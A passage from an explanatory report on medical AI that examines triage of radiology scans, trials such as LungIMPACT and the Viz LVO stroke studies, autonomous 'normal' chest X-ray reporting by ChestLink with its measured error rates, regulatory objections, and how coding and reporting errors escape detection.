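If the radiologist is busy 90% of the time, a scan takes 10 units without triage. If the software flags 10% of scans, a flagged scan takes 1.1 units, hardly more than the reading itself, and an unflagged scan takes 11. The table converts these results to minutes, assuming an average reading time of 10 minutes, and adds two less busy departments.

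| Radiologist busy | Without triage | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 60% of the time | 25 minutes | 11 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% of the time | 100 minutes | 11 minutes | 110 minutes |

Flagging a scan saves 89 minutes in the busiest department but only 4 in the quietest, where scans seldom wait long. If the radiologist in the busiest department finished the current scan before opening a flagged one, the flagged scan would take about 20 minutes instead of 11.

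In the busiest department, an urgent scan that the software misses takes 110 minutes to be read, ten minutes longer than without triage. At 90% sensitivity, urgent scans take 21 minutes on average, but the one in ten that the software misses takes 110 minutes. A doctor who took the missing flag as a sign that the scan was normal could make the delay worse.

Triage doesn't add reading capacity. The average time over all scans in the busiest department is still 100 minutes, because the delays to unflagged scans cancel out the time saved on flagged ones. If flagged and unflagged scans are both read sooner, something besides the order must have changed.

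FDA scientists have built fuller versions of this model. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) added emergency scans that take precedence over any flagged scan, a second radiologist, and different reading times for normal and diseased scans. They checked their formulas against simulations. One example has a single radiologist, a disease prevalence of 10%, and software with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity. They estimated that diseased patients would wait about 2 minutes less on average when the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, and about an hour less when the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. The formulas above give a little over 3 minutes for the 30% case.

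The one-hour figure can't be right, because the average wait in that department without triage is only 40 minutes. A plot in the same paper shows about 36 minutes for nearly identical software, which agrees with the formulas.

Adding a second radiologist reduced the saving. Emergency scans made little difference, even when they were half of the total. Thompson and colleagues also show why a lower threshold doesn't always help. Software that flags nothing or everything leaves the list in its original order and saves no time. Between these extremes, the saving grows as the software catches more disease, then shrinks as false flags fill the front of the queue.

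These models assume a steady flow of scans, but a real list grows over a weekend and shrinks when more staff come in. The models are therefore a better guide to where triage will help than to how many minutes it will save.

### LungIMPACT: faster reports but no faster diagnosis

The best evidence on triage for chest X-rays comes from LungIMPACT, a randomized trial at five NHS trusts in England. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested for adults between July 2023 and December 2024 (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, 2026). NHS England and a cancer charity funded the trial, according to its entry in the public ISRCTN register (*Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time*, 2023). An independent statistician analysed the results without influence from the software's developer.

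The researchers randomized whole weekdays at each site so differences in staffing would even out. On every day of the trial, qXR, software from the Indian company Qure.ai, analysed each X-ray, and the person writing the report could see the result. On prioritization days, the software also sent a notice to the reading list for each X-ray it classed as abnormal, so staff could report it immediately. The trial therefore tested the notice and can't show whether the AI helped people read the images.

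| Median time from the X-ray | Prioritization off | Prioritization on |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To an urgent lung cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to the report changed significantly. Of the 558 patients diagnosed with lung cancer, 269 had their X-ray on a prioritization day. Cancer stage didn't differ significantly between the groups.

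The time saved on reports was too small to matter much. Thirteen hours is about 1% of the 46 days that patients without prioritization waited for a diagnosis. The saving was probably more than 13 hours for flagged X-rays, since the median covers both flagged and unflagged ones. But even if staff had reported every flagged X-ray immediately, they would typically have saved about two days.

Patients spent most of the 46 days waiting for something else, such as a CT scan or an appointment. Woznitza and colleagues note that in April 2025 the median waits in England were two days for the report on a chest X-ray requested by a GP and 15 days for a chest CT. Under national guidance, a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT within 72 hours. In the trial, 241 CT scans took place within 72 hours of an X-ray on prioritization days, and 236 on the other days.

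The trial doesn't rule out a modest effect on time to diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten days. The interval for time to CT is narrower, from 7% shorter to 2% longer, but many of those scans were unrelated to the original X-ray, which could hide a small benefit.

Woznitza and colleagues recommend that English hospitals leave out prioritization when they install AI for these X-rays. This is reasonable, since a gain of a day or two, even if real, would be small compared with the wait for a CT. The researchers expect other chest X-ray software to do no better, because qXR classed the X-ray as abnormal in 503 of the 558 cancer cases, so its misses can't explain the result.

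### Where the software and the reports disagreed

The software and the report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Specialists reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994 (19%). The paper's abstract gives 6,750 cases, but that number includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

Most of the actionable findings (3,077) were incidental ones for the GP to deal with. The reviewers recommended a CT for suspected lung cancer in 672 cases. The reports had not necessarily missed these suspected cancers, because the software's findings could match a report on a tumour but differ from it on heart size.

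False alarms were common. Among the X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed about at least one finding, the software marked a nodule on 7,089, and the reviewers confirmed 1,306 of these, or 18%. That understates the software's general accuracy because it leaves out the X-rays on which the software and the report fully agreed. The software also marked an opacity, a white or hazy patch, on 19,215 of the X-rays with a disagreement, and these alone were a fifth of all X-rays in the trial. If each of these produced a notice on prioritization days, the priority queue was long, which may be one reason reports still took more than a day.

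In an unplanned analysis, Woznitza and colleagues also compared the cancers by what the software and the report had found on the X-ray.

| Report | Software | Cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

When the report was normal but the software's result was abnormal, patients with cancer waited a median of 68 days longer than when both were abnormal, a much larger difference than any achieved through prioritization. A second look at those X-rays might have brought some diagnoses forward by weeks. But "abnormal" could mean any finding, including one unrelated to the cancer, and the reviewers rejected thousands of the software's other findings. Giving everyone with this combination a CT scan might find a few cancers earlier but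 also lengthen the queue for everyone else.

### Why immediate reporting had worked before

An earlier trial without AI, also led by Nick Woznitza, had given reason to expect a better result. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomized half-day sessions at Homerton University Hospital in London. In some sessions, a radiographer trained in reporting was to read each GP-requested X-ray before the patient left the department. In the others, a radiographer reported it within 24 hours. The trial included 8,682 X-rays and 49 lung cancers. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days in the immediate sessions and 63 days in the others.

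Faster reporting can't explain a month's difference by itself, because the standard reports already had a median turnaround of one hour, compared with zero hours, after rounding, in the immediate sessions. The offer of a same-day CT probably mattered more. In the immediate sessions, the hospital made this offer to every patient whose X-ray looked suspicious for lung cancer, while the patient was still there. Fifteen of the patients with lung cancer had a same-day CT.

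The trial was small and ran at one hospital, so the true benefit could be well below 31 days. The researchers also changed the main outcome from time to treatment to time to diagnosis, because they considered the date of diagnosis easier to define. A neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting also had a median of 63 days, which supports the figure for the standard sessions, though it had only 11 cancers.

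Hospitals in LungIMPACT kept their usual procedures by design. Staff could review an X-ray immediately and arrange a same-day CT on any day of the trial, but they rarely had the capacity. Flagging an X-ray on the reading list didn't make a scanner available, and there were 88 same-day CT scans on prioritization days and 84 on the others.

HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes a study that combined an AI flag with immediate follow-up. At a public clinic in San Francisco, software estimated each woman's risk of breast cancer within a year and flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms. The clinic offered the high-risk women an immediate reading and, if necessary, further tests the same day. One hundred women accepted, 94 got an immediate reading, and 26 had same-day tests. They waited 99.1% less time for a result than the comparison group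 and 87.2% less time for a biopsy.

This wasn't a randomized trial, so the women who accepted may have differed from the rest. But such differences are unlikely to explain a 99% reduction, since the clinic read these women's mammograms while they waited. It's less clear whether a clinic could do the same for all 525 women without delaying other patients.

### Stroke alerts that go to the treating team

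Some strokes happen when a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries (a large vessel occlusion). A specialist can often remove the clot through a thin tube, a procedure called thrombectomy, but it works less well the longer the brain has gone without blood, so a delay of minutes matters. A patient waiting weeks for a lung cancer diagnosis gains little from a report that comes a few hours sooner.

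Viz LVO, made by the American company Viz.ai, looks for these blockages on CT scans of the blood vessels. UTHealth Houston, whose researchers led the main trial, says the software alerts doctors on their phones within moments of the scan. The radiologist still interprets the scan, but the treatment team can start preparing before the report is ready.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a trial in which four stroke centres switched on the software at different times, in random order. Over one year, 243 patients had a thrombectomy, and the procedure began 11 minutes sooner with the software, a statistically significant difference. Radiology Business' *AI-powered stroke triage software meaningfully reduces treatment times, randomized trial finds* adds that the centres got a secure messaging system along with the alerts. Some of the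 11 minutes may therefore have come from easier communication between doctors, which a hospital could improve without AI.

Thompson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 3.9% of stroke patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that doctors treated them. If the benefit is proportional, treating patients 11 minutes sooner would help about three in every 100. That benefit is worthwhile for a scan the hospital was doing anyway, but the trial would have needed far more than 243 patients to detect it.

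The alerts don't seem to have led doctors to treat more patients. In *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate*, Sheth (2023) reports on a cluster-randomized trial in which the software and its team-wide messages did not significantly change the share of patients with these blockages who had a thrombectomy. Viz.ai publishes this summary on its own website, although the result doesn't help sell the product. The result suggests that doctors were already recognizing most of the treatable strokes and that the alerts mainly saved time.

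Newer studies also report time savings, though with weaker designs. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 84 thrombectomy patients treated before one centre adopted Viz LVO in July 2020 with 138 treated afterwards. It reports a shorter time from the hospital door to the start of the procedure after adoption. But the later period coincided with most of the first two years of the covid pandemic, and one researcher works for Viz.ai.

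*Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a 2026 review, describes another before-and-after study, by Field and colleagues, of 262 patients at a large stroke centre and the smaller hospitals that sent patients there. Patients at the large centre started treatment 15 minutes sooner after it adopted Viz.ai's software, close to the randomized result. Transfers from smaller hospitals that used the software took 37 minutes less. Alerts may help most with transfers, because specialists at the large centre can see the scan and agree to take the patient without waiting for a series of phone calls.

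### SimonMed's faster fracture reports

The largest recent claim for triage comes from a November 2026 release by SimonMed (2026), covering more than 510,000 X-rays of bones and joints at over 200 of its centres. The company's before-and-after study compared turnaround in 2022, before it introduced AI prioritization, with turnaround up to full integration in 2025. For X-rays that showed a fracture, the average time to the report fell by 83.8%, from about two days to under eight hours.

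A saving of that size is plausible because when reports take two days, the backlog is long and a flag can move a scan past most of it. Fracture flags are also correct more often than flags for rare diseases. In May, SimonMed (2026) publicized a study by its own chief medical officer and others of fracture software from the French company AZmed. In the study, the software had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 96.4%. If 20% of the X-rays showed a fracture, 87% of the flags would be correct, compared with 15.5% in the earlier example.

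But SimonMed also reports that turnaround improved for X-rays without a fracture, and presents this as evidence that triage did no harm to routine work. Reordering can't produce that result, because if the same radiologists read the same number of scans at the same speed, faster reports for fractures mean slower reports for the rest. Something else must have changed. SimonMed may have hired more radiologists or spread the work better across its centres. The software may also have sped up routine work, but by giving radiologists AI results that helped them read normal X-rays faster, rather than by reordering the list.

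AZmed's *6 Times Faster Turnaround Time on Fracture Reports* says SimonMed's volume of injury X-rays rose by 20% in 2023. With the same staff, that increase should have made everyone wait longer, so the fall in turnaround time for all X-rays makes it more likely that reading capacity increased.

Most of the improvement in turnaround came early. In 2023, AuntMinnie reported a SimonMed study of 50,682 patients in which the average turnaround for fractures fell from 47.5 to 8.5 hours. The 2026 study extends that result to more centres and later years, and shows that the improvement lasted. But it doesn't provide a better comparison group, and over a longer follow-up a company has more time to make other changes that could also affect turnaround.

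The release gives neither the starting turnaround for X-rays without a fracture nor the size of the improvement. Suppose that turnaround fell from 48 hours to 24, and whatever caused the fall would have helped fracture reports equally. Fracture reports would then have taken 24 hours without triage, so triage would account for 16 of the 40 hours saved. If the turnaround for X-rays without a fracture fell only to 46 hours, triage would account for nearly all of the saving.

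SimonMed also has an interest in a good result. It has used AZmed's software since 2023 and supplied data for one of the company's FDA clearances, although the November release doesn't name the product studied. The study measured when reports were ready, and SimonMed has not published whether patients with fractures got treatment sooner.

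## How some scans are reported normal without a radiologist

After triage, a radiologist still reads every scan. Software that reports scans as normal by itself removes that reading, so it reports only high-confidence normals, the scans it scores as very unlikely to show anything abnormal.

### How ChestLink clears an X-ray

Oxipit's ChestLink received its CE mark, the European certificate that a device meets safety and performance rules, in March 2022. It accepts only upright, back-to-front chest X-rays of adults, according to *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula et al., 2022). *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a page by the consultancy Hardian Health, quotes the product's official purpose, which is to write the final report only when the software is confident that the X-ray has no "actionable" finding. That report goes directly to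 the hospital's image archive.

Like coding software, ChestLink uses a confidence threshold, but it can only finish a case by reporting the X-ray as normal. Oxipit tuned it to miss as little disease as possible, so it also sends most normal X-rays to a radiologist. These extra X-rays take up radiologists' time but don't endanger patients.

Oxipit gives two reasons for limiting autonomous reports to normal X-rays. Radiologists often disagree about faint shadows on an X-ray, whereas some X-rays look normal to any radiologist. Radiologists also know the patient's history, while the software sees only the image. But the missing history can matter for normal X-rays too. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist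 who has read the request can recommend one.

Oxipit recommends that a hospital introduce ChestLink in three stages:

1. The software analyses the hospital's old X-rays, which shows how many it could have cleared there.
2. It drafts reports on new X-rays, and staff at the hospital and at Oxipit check them.
3. It issues final reports on high-confidence normals by itself, and the hospital follows the results on a dashboard.

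The first two stages need a lot of X-rays to show that serious errors are rare. If a hospital finds no serious miss among n cleared X-rays, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious misses is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would need 3,000 cleared X-rays without a serious miss. If the software clears 15% to 20% of X-rays, the hospital has to test 15,000 to 20,000 in all.

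Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands ran a test of about this size. *Transforming radiology workflows*, Oxipit's case study of the hospital, reports a validation on some 20,000 chest X-rays, nearly a year's worth for Leiden. A small hospital would need several years to collect that many. The calculation also shows that little can be concluded from Oxipit's claim, reported in The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*, that ChestLink made zero "clinically relevant" errors in its pilots. The article doesn't give the number of X-rays cleared, and zero errors in 300 would be compatible with a true error rate of one in 100.

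### How many cleared X-rays were abnormal

Oxipit and most researchers emphasize sensitivity, but a patient whose X-ray the software has cleared needs to know the chance that the result is wrong. Hardian Health seems to have confused the two, taking a sensitivity of 99% to mean that about 99 in 100 of ChestLink's "normal" results would be right.

The two figures were far apart in a Danish study. Researchers ran ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at four hospitals in and around Copenhagen, according to *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023), a news summary from the Radiological Society of North America. Two chest radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, decided which X-rays were abnormal without seeing the software's results. They judged 429 to be normal, and ChestLink cleared 120 of these.

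The other 1,100 X-rays were abnormal, and the software recognized 1,090 of them, a sensitivity of 99.1% (Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*). It therefore cleared ten abnormal X-rays along with the 120 normal ones. The share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal is

10 / (10 + 120) = 7.7%.

Of the ten misses among the 130 cleared X-rays (about one in 13), only one had a finding that the researchers classed as critical. That X-ray, from a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, showed very faint signs of pneumonia. It was also listed as normal in the hospital's own radiology report, and a CT scan five hours later showed the pneumonia. One critical miss in 130 is 0.8%, but with so few X-rays the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4%.

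The hospitals' radiology reports missed 6.5% of the 617 critical X-rays, or about 40, while the software missed one. ChestLink missed so few because it declined to clear 1,399 of the 1,529 X-rays, including 309 normal ones, so the result doesn't show that it reads better than a radiologist. The Danish researchers call the comparison "not meaningful", since a radiologist who declined to clear any doubtful X-ray could probably match the software.

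The Finnish study by Keski-Filppula and colleagues produced a much lower figure. ChestLink cleared 1,701 of 9,579 X-rays of primary-care patients in the city of Oulu, and the researchers counted nine of these as missed abnormalities:

9 / 1,701 = 0.5%.

Four of the nine patients had a slightly enlarged heart and four had slight cloudiness in the lungs, which might have been mild pneumonia. The ninth had a little fluid around one lung. The researchers calculated a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%.

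But the original radiologists had described an abnormality on 164 of the cleared X-rays, or 9.6%. That total combines the 156 in the study's main count with eight that its report-reading program had overlooked. Two radiologists on the research team reviewed these images and dismissed all but those nine findings. The dismissed findings included healed rib fractures and slight thickening of the lung's lining. They also included findings visible only from the side, because the software couldn't yet analyse side views.

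Dismissing a healed rib is reasonable when a GP wants to know whether the patient has a treatable disease. But the team re-examined only X-rays that ChestLink had cleared and that were abnormal according to the original report, so the second reading could lower the count of misses but not raise it. Measured against the original reports, ChestLink's sensitivity would have been about 97%. One of the researchers worked for Oxipit, which omits him from the author list in its own summary of the study.

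In the largest test, a UK audit, Sonam Vadera, a medical student at University Hospital Birmingham, and colleagues compared ChestLink's results with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. The software cleared 9,821 as normal, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, a preview of their conference talk. In 426 cases, the software's result was normal but the clinician had reported an abnormality. The team considered 15 of these clinically significant.

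| Study | X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays | Cleared with any abnormality | Cleared with one that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 130 | 8.5% | 10 (7.7%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| Finland | 1,701 | 17.8% | 164 (9.6%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| UK | 9,821 | 11.9% | 426 (4.3%) | 15 (0.15%) |

The last column uses each team's own definition: "critical" in Denmark, "potentially significant" in Finland and "clinically significant" in the UK. The three studies' results are more similar than their headline figures suggest. Between 4% and 10% of the cleared X-rays had some abnormality, and under 1% had one that the researchers thought mattered. ChestLink is evidently much better at ruling out important disease than at recognizing a completely normal chest. It also cleared a far smaller share of X-rays than the "up to 30%" of daily work that Oxipit advertised in 2022.

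The number of errors counted depends on what "normal" means, and Nash and colleagues note that radiologists have no agreed definition. An X-ray that is normal for an 80-year-old with chronic lung disease would be alarming in a healthy 25-year-old. They want the profession or regulators to settle the definition before any hospital relies on it, and want AI makers to publish the one they used.

Another weakness of the Finnish and UK studies is that they treated radiologists' reports as correct, so if the report and the software both missed a disease, the X-ray counted as correctly cleared. In LungIMPACT, 33 patients with lung cancer had X-rays that were normal according to both the report and the software. Some of those tumours may have been impossible to see, but comparing the software with reports can't distinguish these from visible tumours that were missed.

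Other software has missed more serious disease. Keski-Filppula and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dyer and colleagues in which an algorithm classified 584 X-rays as normal with high confidence. Four of them (0.7%) had critical findings, including two lung masses.

### Why the same software is safer in healthier patients

The Danish hospitals had far more abnormal X-rays than a typical clinic, and this raised the share of errors among the cleared ones. If p is the share of all X-rays that are abnormal, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, the share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal is

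p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)t].

The table applies this formula to four groups of patients. Two come from the studies above. The third comes from *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024), which examined 522 X-rays of GP patients and outpatients at the Frimley Health NHS trust in England and found 12% abnormal. The fourth uses 1%, the low end of the 1% to 20% range that a 2026 review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, gives for chest X-rays.

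| Share of all X-rays that are abnormal | Cleared X-rays that are abnormal, at the Danish accuracy | Cleared X-rays that are abnormal, at the Finnish accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (Danish hospitals) | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| 51.5% (Oulu) | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 12% (Frimley) | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| 1% (low end of the range) | 0.03% | 0.005% |

At the Danish accuracy, the error share falls from one in 13 to about one in 3,000 with no change in the software. This is a good reason to start with routine check-ups instead of hospital wards. The software also clears a larger share of X-rays in healthier groups. In Denmark it correctly cleared 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays, compared with 7.8% overall.

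Much of the remaining difference between the columns probably comes from definitions, because the Finnish team dismissed many minor findings. Definitions may also explain why half the X-rays in Oulu were abnormal but only an eighth at Frimley, though both groups came mostly from outside hospital wards.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity stays the same in healthier patients, which may not be true. People who feel well tend to have earlier and fainter disease than people in hospital, and that is the kind the software misses. The Danish results are reassuring on this point, because ChestLink missed no critical or otherwise notable finding among the outpatients.

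A low error rate among cleared X-rays is also weaker evidence of accuracy when disease is rare, because a program that cleared every X-ray would seldom be wrong. A hospital should therefore ask for both that rate and the share of diseased patients whose X-rays the software cleared.

### Certified software that doctors still check

All three studies ran the software on X-rays that clinicians had reported in the usual way, so no patient's care depended on the result. There is much less evidence from unsupervised use. In 2022, Oxipit expected the first clinical deployments in early 2023. In a February 2026 release, it was still advertising "the world's only autonomous healthy chest X-ray reporting solution" but named no hospital running it unsupervised (Oxipit, 2026).

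The polyclinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, is the publicly announced customer most likely to issue reports without a radiologist's review, because most people at its routine check-ups are presumably healthy. But its contract doesn't prove that it does this, or show how many X-rays are involved. Norway's Vestre Viken trust has announced only a pilot.

Leiden began working with Oxipit in 2018 but has not moved to autonomous reporting. According to Oxipit's case study, Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act require a physician to validate a result before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. The AI Act applies in Lithuania too, so if this reading is right, the Act would also rule out unsupervised reports in Kaunas.

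ChestLink could save the hospital at Leiden between 170 and 310 hours of reading time a year, at most about a fifth of one full-time job. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, each of which takes three to four minutes to read, and in its tests the software could clear 15% to 20% of them. Some of the saved time is lost if a physician has to validate each cleared X-ray. Leiden is studying whether a slightly lower sensitivity would let the software clear many more X-rays, and early pilots are testing whether radiographers or physician assistants could do this validation.

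A CE mark doesn't settle whether a hospital may use a product without supervision. EU rules put diagnostic software in class III, the strictest, if a decision based on it could cause death, and in class IIb if the worst outcome is a serious deterioration in health. ChestLink is in class IIb. Hardian Health supposes that Oxipit argued a missed finding wouldn't kill, since an X-ray that can wait three months in a backlog can't be very urgent. That argument is plausible for routine X-rays but weaker for emergency patients, and a missed lung cancer can be fatal even outside emergencies.

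Hospitals must also follow radiation law, which Hardian Health interprets as making a qualified person responsible for evaluating an X-ray in both the EU and the UK. Nash and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that autonomous reporting is "currently legally prohibited" in the UK because a human must be the final signatory of each report. Patients would also have a right under data-protection law to refuse a fully automated decision.

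British hospitals have therefore used AI results on normal X-rays only with human review. The UK company behold.ai says it gained clearance in 2020 for software that diagnoses normal chest X-rays, but The Verge reported in 2022 that regulators still required a radiologist to review every decision the software made. In LungIMPACT, staff at the five NHS trusts reported every X-ray, including those the software classed as normal, and found an abnormality on 22 of the "normal" X-rays from patients with lung cancer. If the trusts had let the software report "normal" X-rays on its own, no human would have reported those 22. A stricter confidence threshold would have cleared fewer of them, though the trial didn't test one.

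### Eye screening and breast screening

Autonomous diagnosis in the United States began with eye care in 2018, when the FDA authorized a tool that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. The tool looks only for this disease, in patients already diagnosed with diabetes, and gives both positive and negative results without a specialist. Patients with a positive result see an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm. Those with a negative result return for their next routine screening, which may catch anything the tool missed. By contrast, a patient whose chest X-ray for a cough is reported normal may have no later screening scheduled that could catch a missed finding.

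Breast screening also repeats at regular intervals, and AI can be used in it in two ways. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. If AI replaces one of them, a radiologist still sees every image and can find a cancer that the software missed. Alternatively, the software can report low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them. Vara's certificate covers this second use.

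A hypothetical programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer. The software detects 95% of the cancers and clears 60% of the healthy women. It therefore clears 5,967 mammograms, three of which show cancer. Those three are about one in 2,000 of the cleared mammograms and one in 20 of the cancers. If the software replaces only one of two readers, the remaining radiologist could still find them.

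In April 2026 the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said it could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulation allowed (Semafor, *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI*, 2026). He called AI "better than human beings" at spotting breast cancers. Even if that is true on average, AI could still miss cancers that a radiologist would have found, so the cancers it misses on mammograms that no radiologist reads need to be counted separately.

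### The radiology societies' objection

Two years before ChestLink's certification, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and RSNA wrote to the FDA after its workshop on AI in imaging, asking it to hold off on creating a regulatory path for autonomous imaging software (ACR and RSNA, 2020). According to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they argued that scanners and imaging methods vary so much that software that works at one hospital may fail at another. They also saw no reliable way to confirm that the software kept working over time, and they doubted that it could take account of a patient's circumstances or notice unexpected findings as a radiologist does.

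They wanted makers to prove their products under supervision first. For early autonomous use, they suggested software that looks for undiagnosed chronic conditions, such as osteoporosis, on scans done for other reasons. Such software adds a check to the radiologist's reading without replacing any of it.

Later evidence partly answers the first objection. ChestLink's sensitivity was above 96% at each of the four Danish hospitals, although all four were in one region. The second objection still stands. When the FDA asked how hospitals monitor AI, ACR (2025) described comparing the AI's output with radiologists' final reports, which it calls the "primary clinical reference standard". A cleared X-ray has no such report, so the hospital would need radiologists to read a sample of the cleared scans.

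The societies' tone has softened somewhat. A joint statement by several radiology societies, published in RSNA's journal in January 2024, offers ways to assess whether a tool is suitable for "possible autonomous function" (AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*). But ACR still assumes that a doctor will be in charge. In a letter to the FDA about triage and detection software, ACR (2026) asked that makers supply exempted products only to sites whose main users can interpret images without the software. It described AI's role as "augmenting—rather than substituting for—expert clinical judgment". The letter concerns assistive products, but that principle is hard to reconcile with an X-ray report that no doctor has read. In December 2026 ACR launched an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility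 AI Accreditation Program*, 2026).

Radiologists disagree about whether AI should read chest X-rays on its own. At RSNA's 2025 meeting, Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania argued that doctors no longer rely on chest X-rays for diagnosis, so reporting them doesn't require a medical degree. He compared the task to a white blood cell count, which a machine reports without a pathologist checking it (Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*). Warren Gefter, an emeritus radiologist at the same university, considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous reading. In an informal poll, 68.4% sided with Gefter (RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*).

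The poll asked about reading all chest X-rays, which is much harder than clearing only the obviously normal ones. An objection from Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford, also concerns a broader task. She estimates that 15% to 20% of AI-written reports contain invented or unsupported statements, but her figure comes from generative models that draft full reports. ChestLink finishes a report only when it finds nothing abnormal, so its dangerous error is missing a disease.

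The makers justify autonomy mostly by pointing to the shortage of radiologists. Oxipit says that radiology departments in developed countries lack a third of the staff they need, and that "systematic healthcare shortcomings", not technology, are driving the move to autonomy. It also addresses the worry about differences between hospitals by introducing its software in three stages, with each hospital testing it on its own X-rays first.

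The shortage of radiologists doesn't make the software more accurate, but it means the alternative may be a long wait. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. In the UK audit, about one in 650 X-rays the software cleared had a clinically significant abnormality. A hospital might accept that risk if its patients would otherwise wait a month, but it would have much less reason to if a radiologist could read the X-rays within an hour.

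## How errors are caught, and which ones escape

If software makes a mistake on a case it finishes alone, someone may still find it later, depending on what information they have and whether they have a reason to look.

### Following a mistake through each system

Suppose coding software bills the chest X-ray of the man with the cough as two views (71046) when the radiographer took only one (71045). The hospital and the payer first run automatic checks for problems such as deleted codes, missing details or a diagnosis that doesn't justify the exam. The claim passes because a two-view X-ray for pneumonia is ordinary, so the payer has no reason to deny it. The first person who can see the mistake is an auditor who opens the radiologist's report and finds only one view. The hospital's auditor or, later, the payer's will do this only if the chart is selected for audit.

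Triage errors usually surface sooner. If the software fails to flag a collapsed lung, the radiologist can still find it when reading the scan later, so the error normally lasts only until then. But the missing flag can make the radiologist less suspicious. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* gives the example of a brain bleed that AI misses on a scan, and calls trust in such a result "automation complacency".

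A false normal report can stay hidden for months. If software clears an X-ray that shows a small tumour, no radiologist is due to look at it. The hospital may find the tumour if its radiologists reread a sample of cleared scans that includes this one. Otherwise, a later scan will probably show it, perhaps after the patient has become ill. In LungIMPACT, patients with lung cancer whose X-rays both the software and the report had classed as normal waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis. Even after the diagnosis, the hospital will learn that its software missed the cancer only if someone goes back to the old X-ray.

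The main check on notes written by AI scribes is the clinician's editing before signing. After that, the patient may be the only person who can spot an invented diagnosis, as Jay Anders did in his own record.

### Why a low denial rate doesn't prove accuracy

Payers contest overcharges to save money, but have no financial reason to report undercharges, which would raise what they pay. Hospitals look for undercharges themselves, using tools that search charts for missed diagnoses. But a hospital has no immediate financial reason to look for unsupported diagnoses that raise its payment, and the payer can't recognize them without the chart, because a false anaemia code looks the same on a claim as a true one. One Blue Cross plan rejected most of the anaemia codes that its reviewers checked against charts.

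Official statistics can have the same bias. Medicare pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses, and CMS's *Part C Improper Payment Measure* estimates the errors in those payments. For 2023, it estimated $21.43 billion in overpayments and $2.23 billion in underpayments. However, since the 2020 payment year, CMS has not counted diagnoses that its reviewers find in the records but the insurer never reported. In the first results under this policy, measured underpayments fell from 3.55% of spending to 0.49%. Most of that drop probably came from the policy change rather than from better reporting by insurers.

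A hospital's denial rate has a similar problem. In an invented example, a payer receives 10,000 claims from each of two coding tools and denies 20% of overcharges, no undercharges and, by mistake, 0.2% of correct claims.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharges | 100 | 300 |
| Undercharges | 500 | 0 |
| Share of claims with an error | 6% | 3% |
| Overcharges denied | 20 | 60 |
| Correct claims denied | 19 | 19 |
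| Denial rate | 0.39% | 0.79% |

Tool A makes twice as many errors but has half the denial rate. A hospital that chose between the tools by denial rate would pick the less accurate one and lose money on the undercharges.

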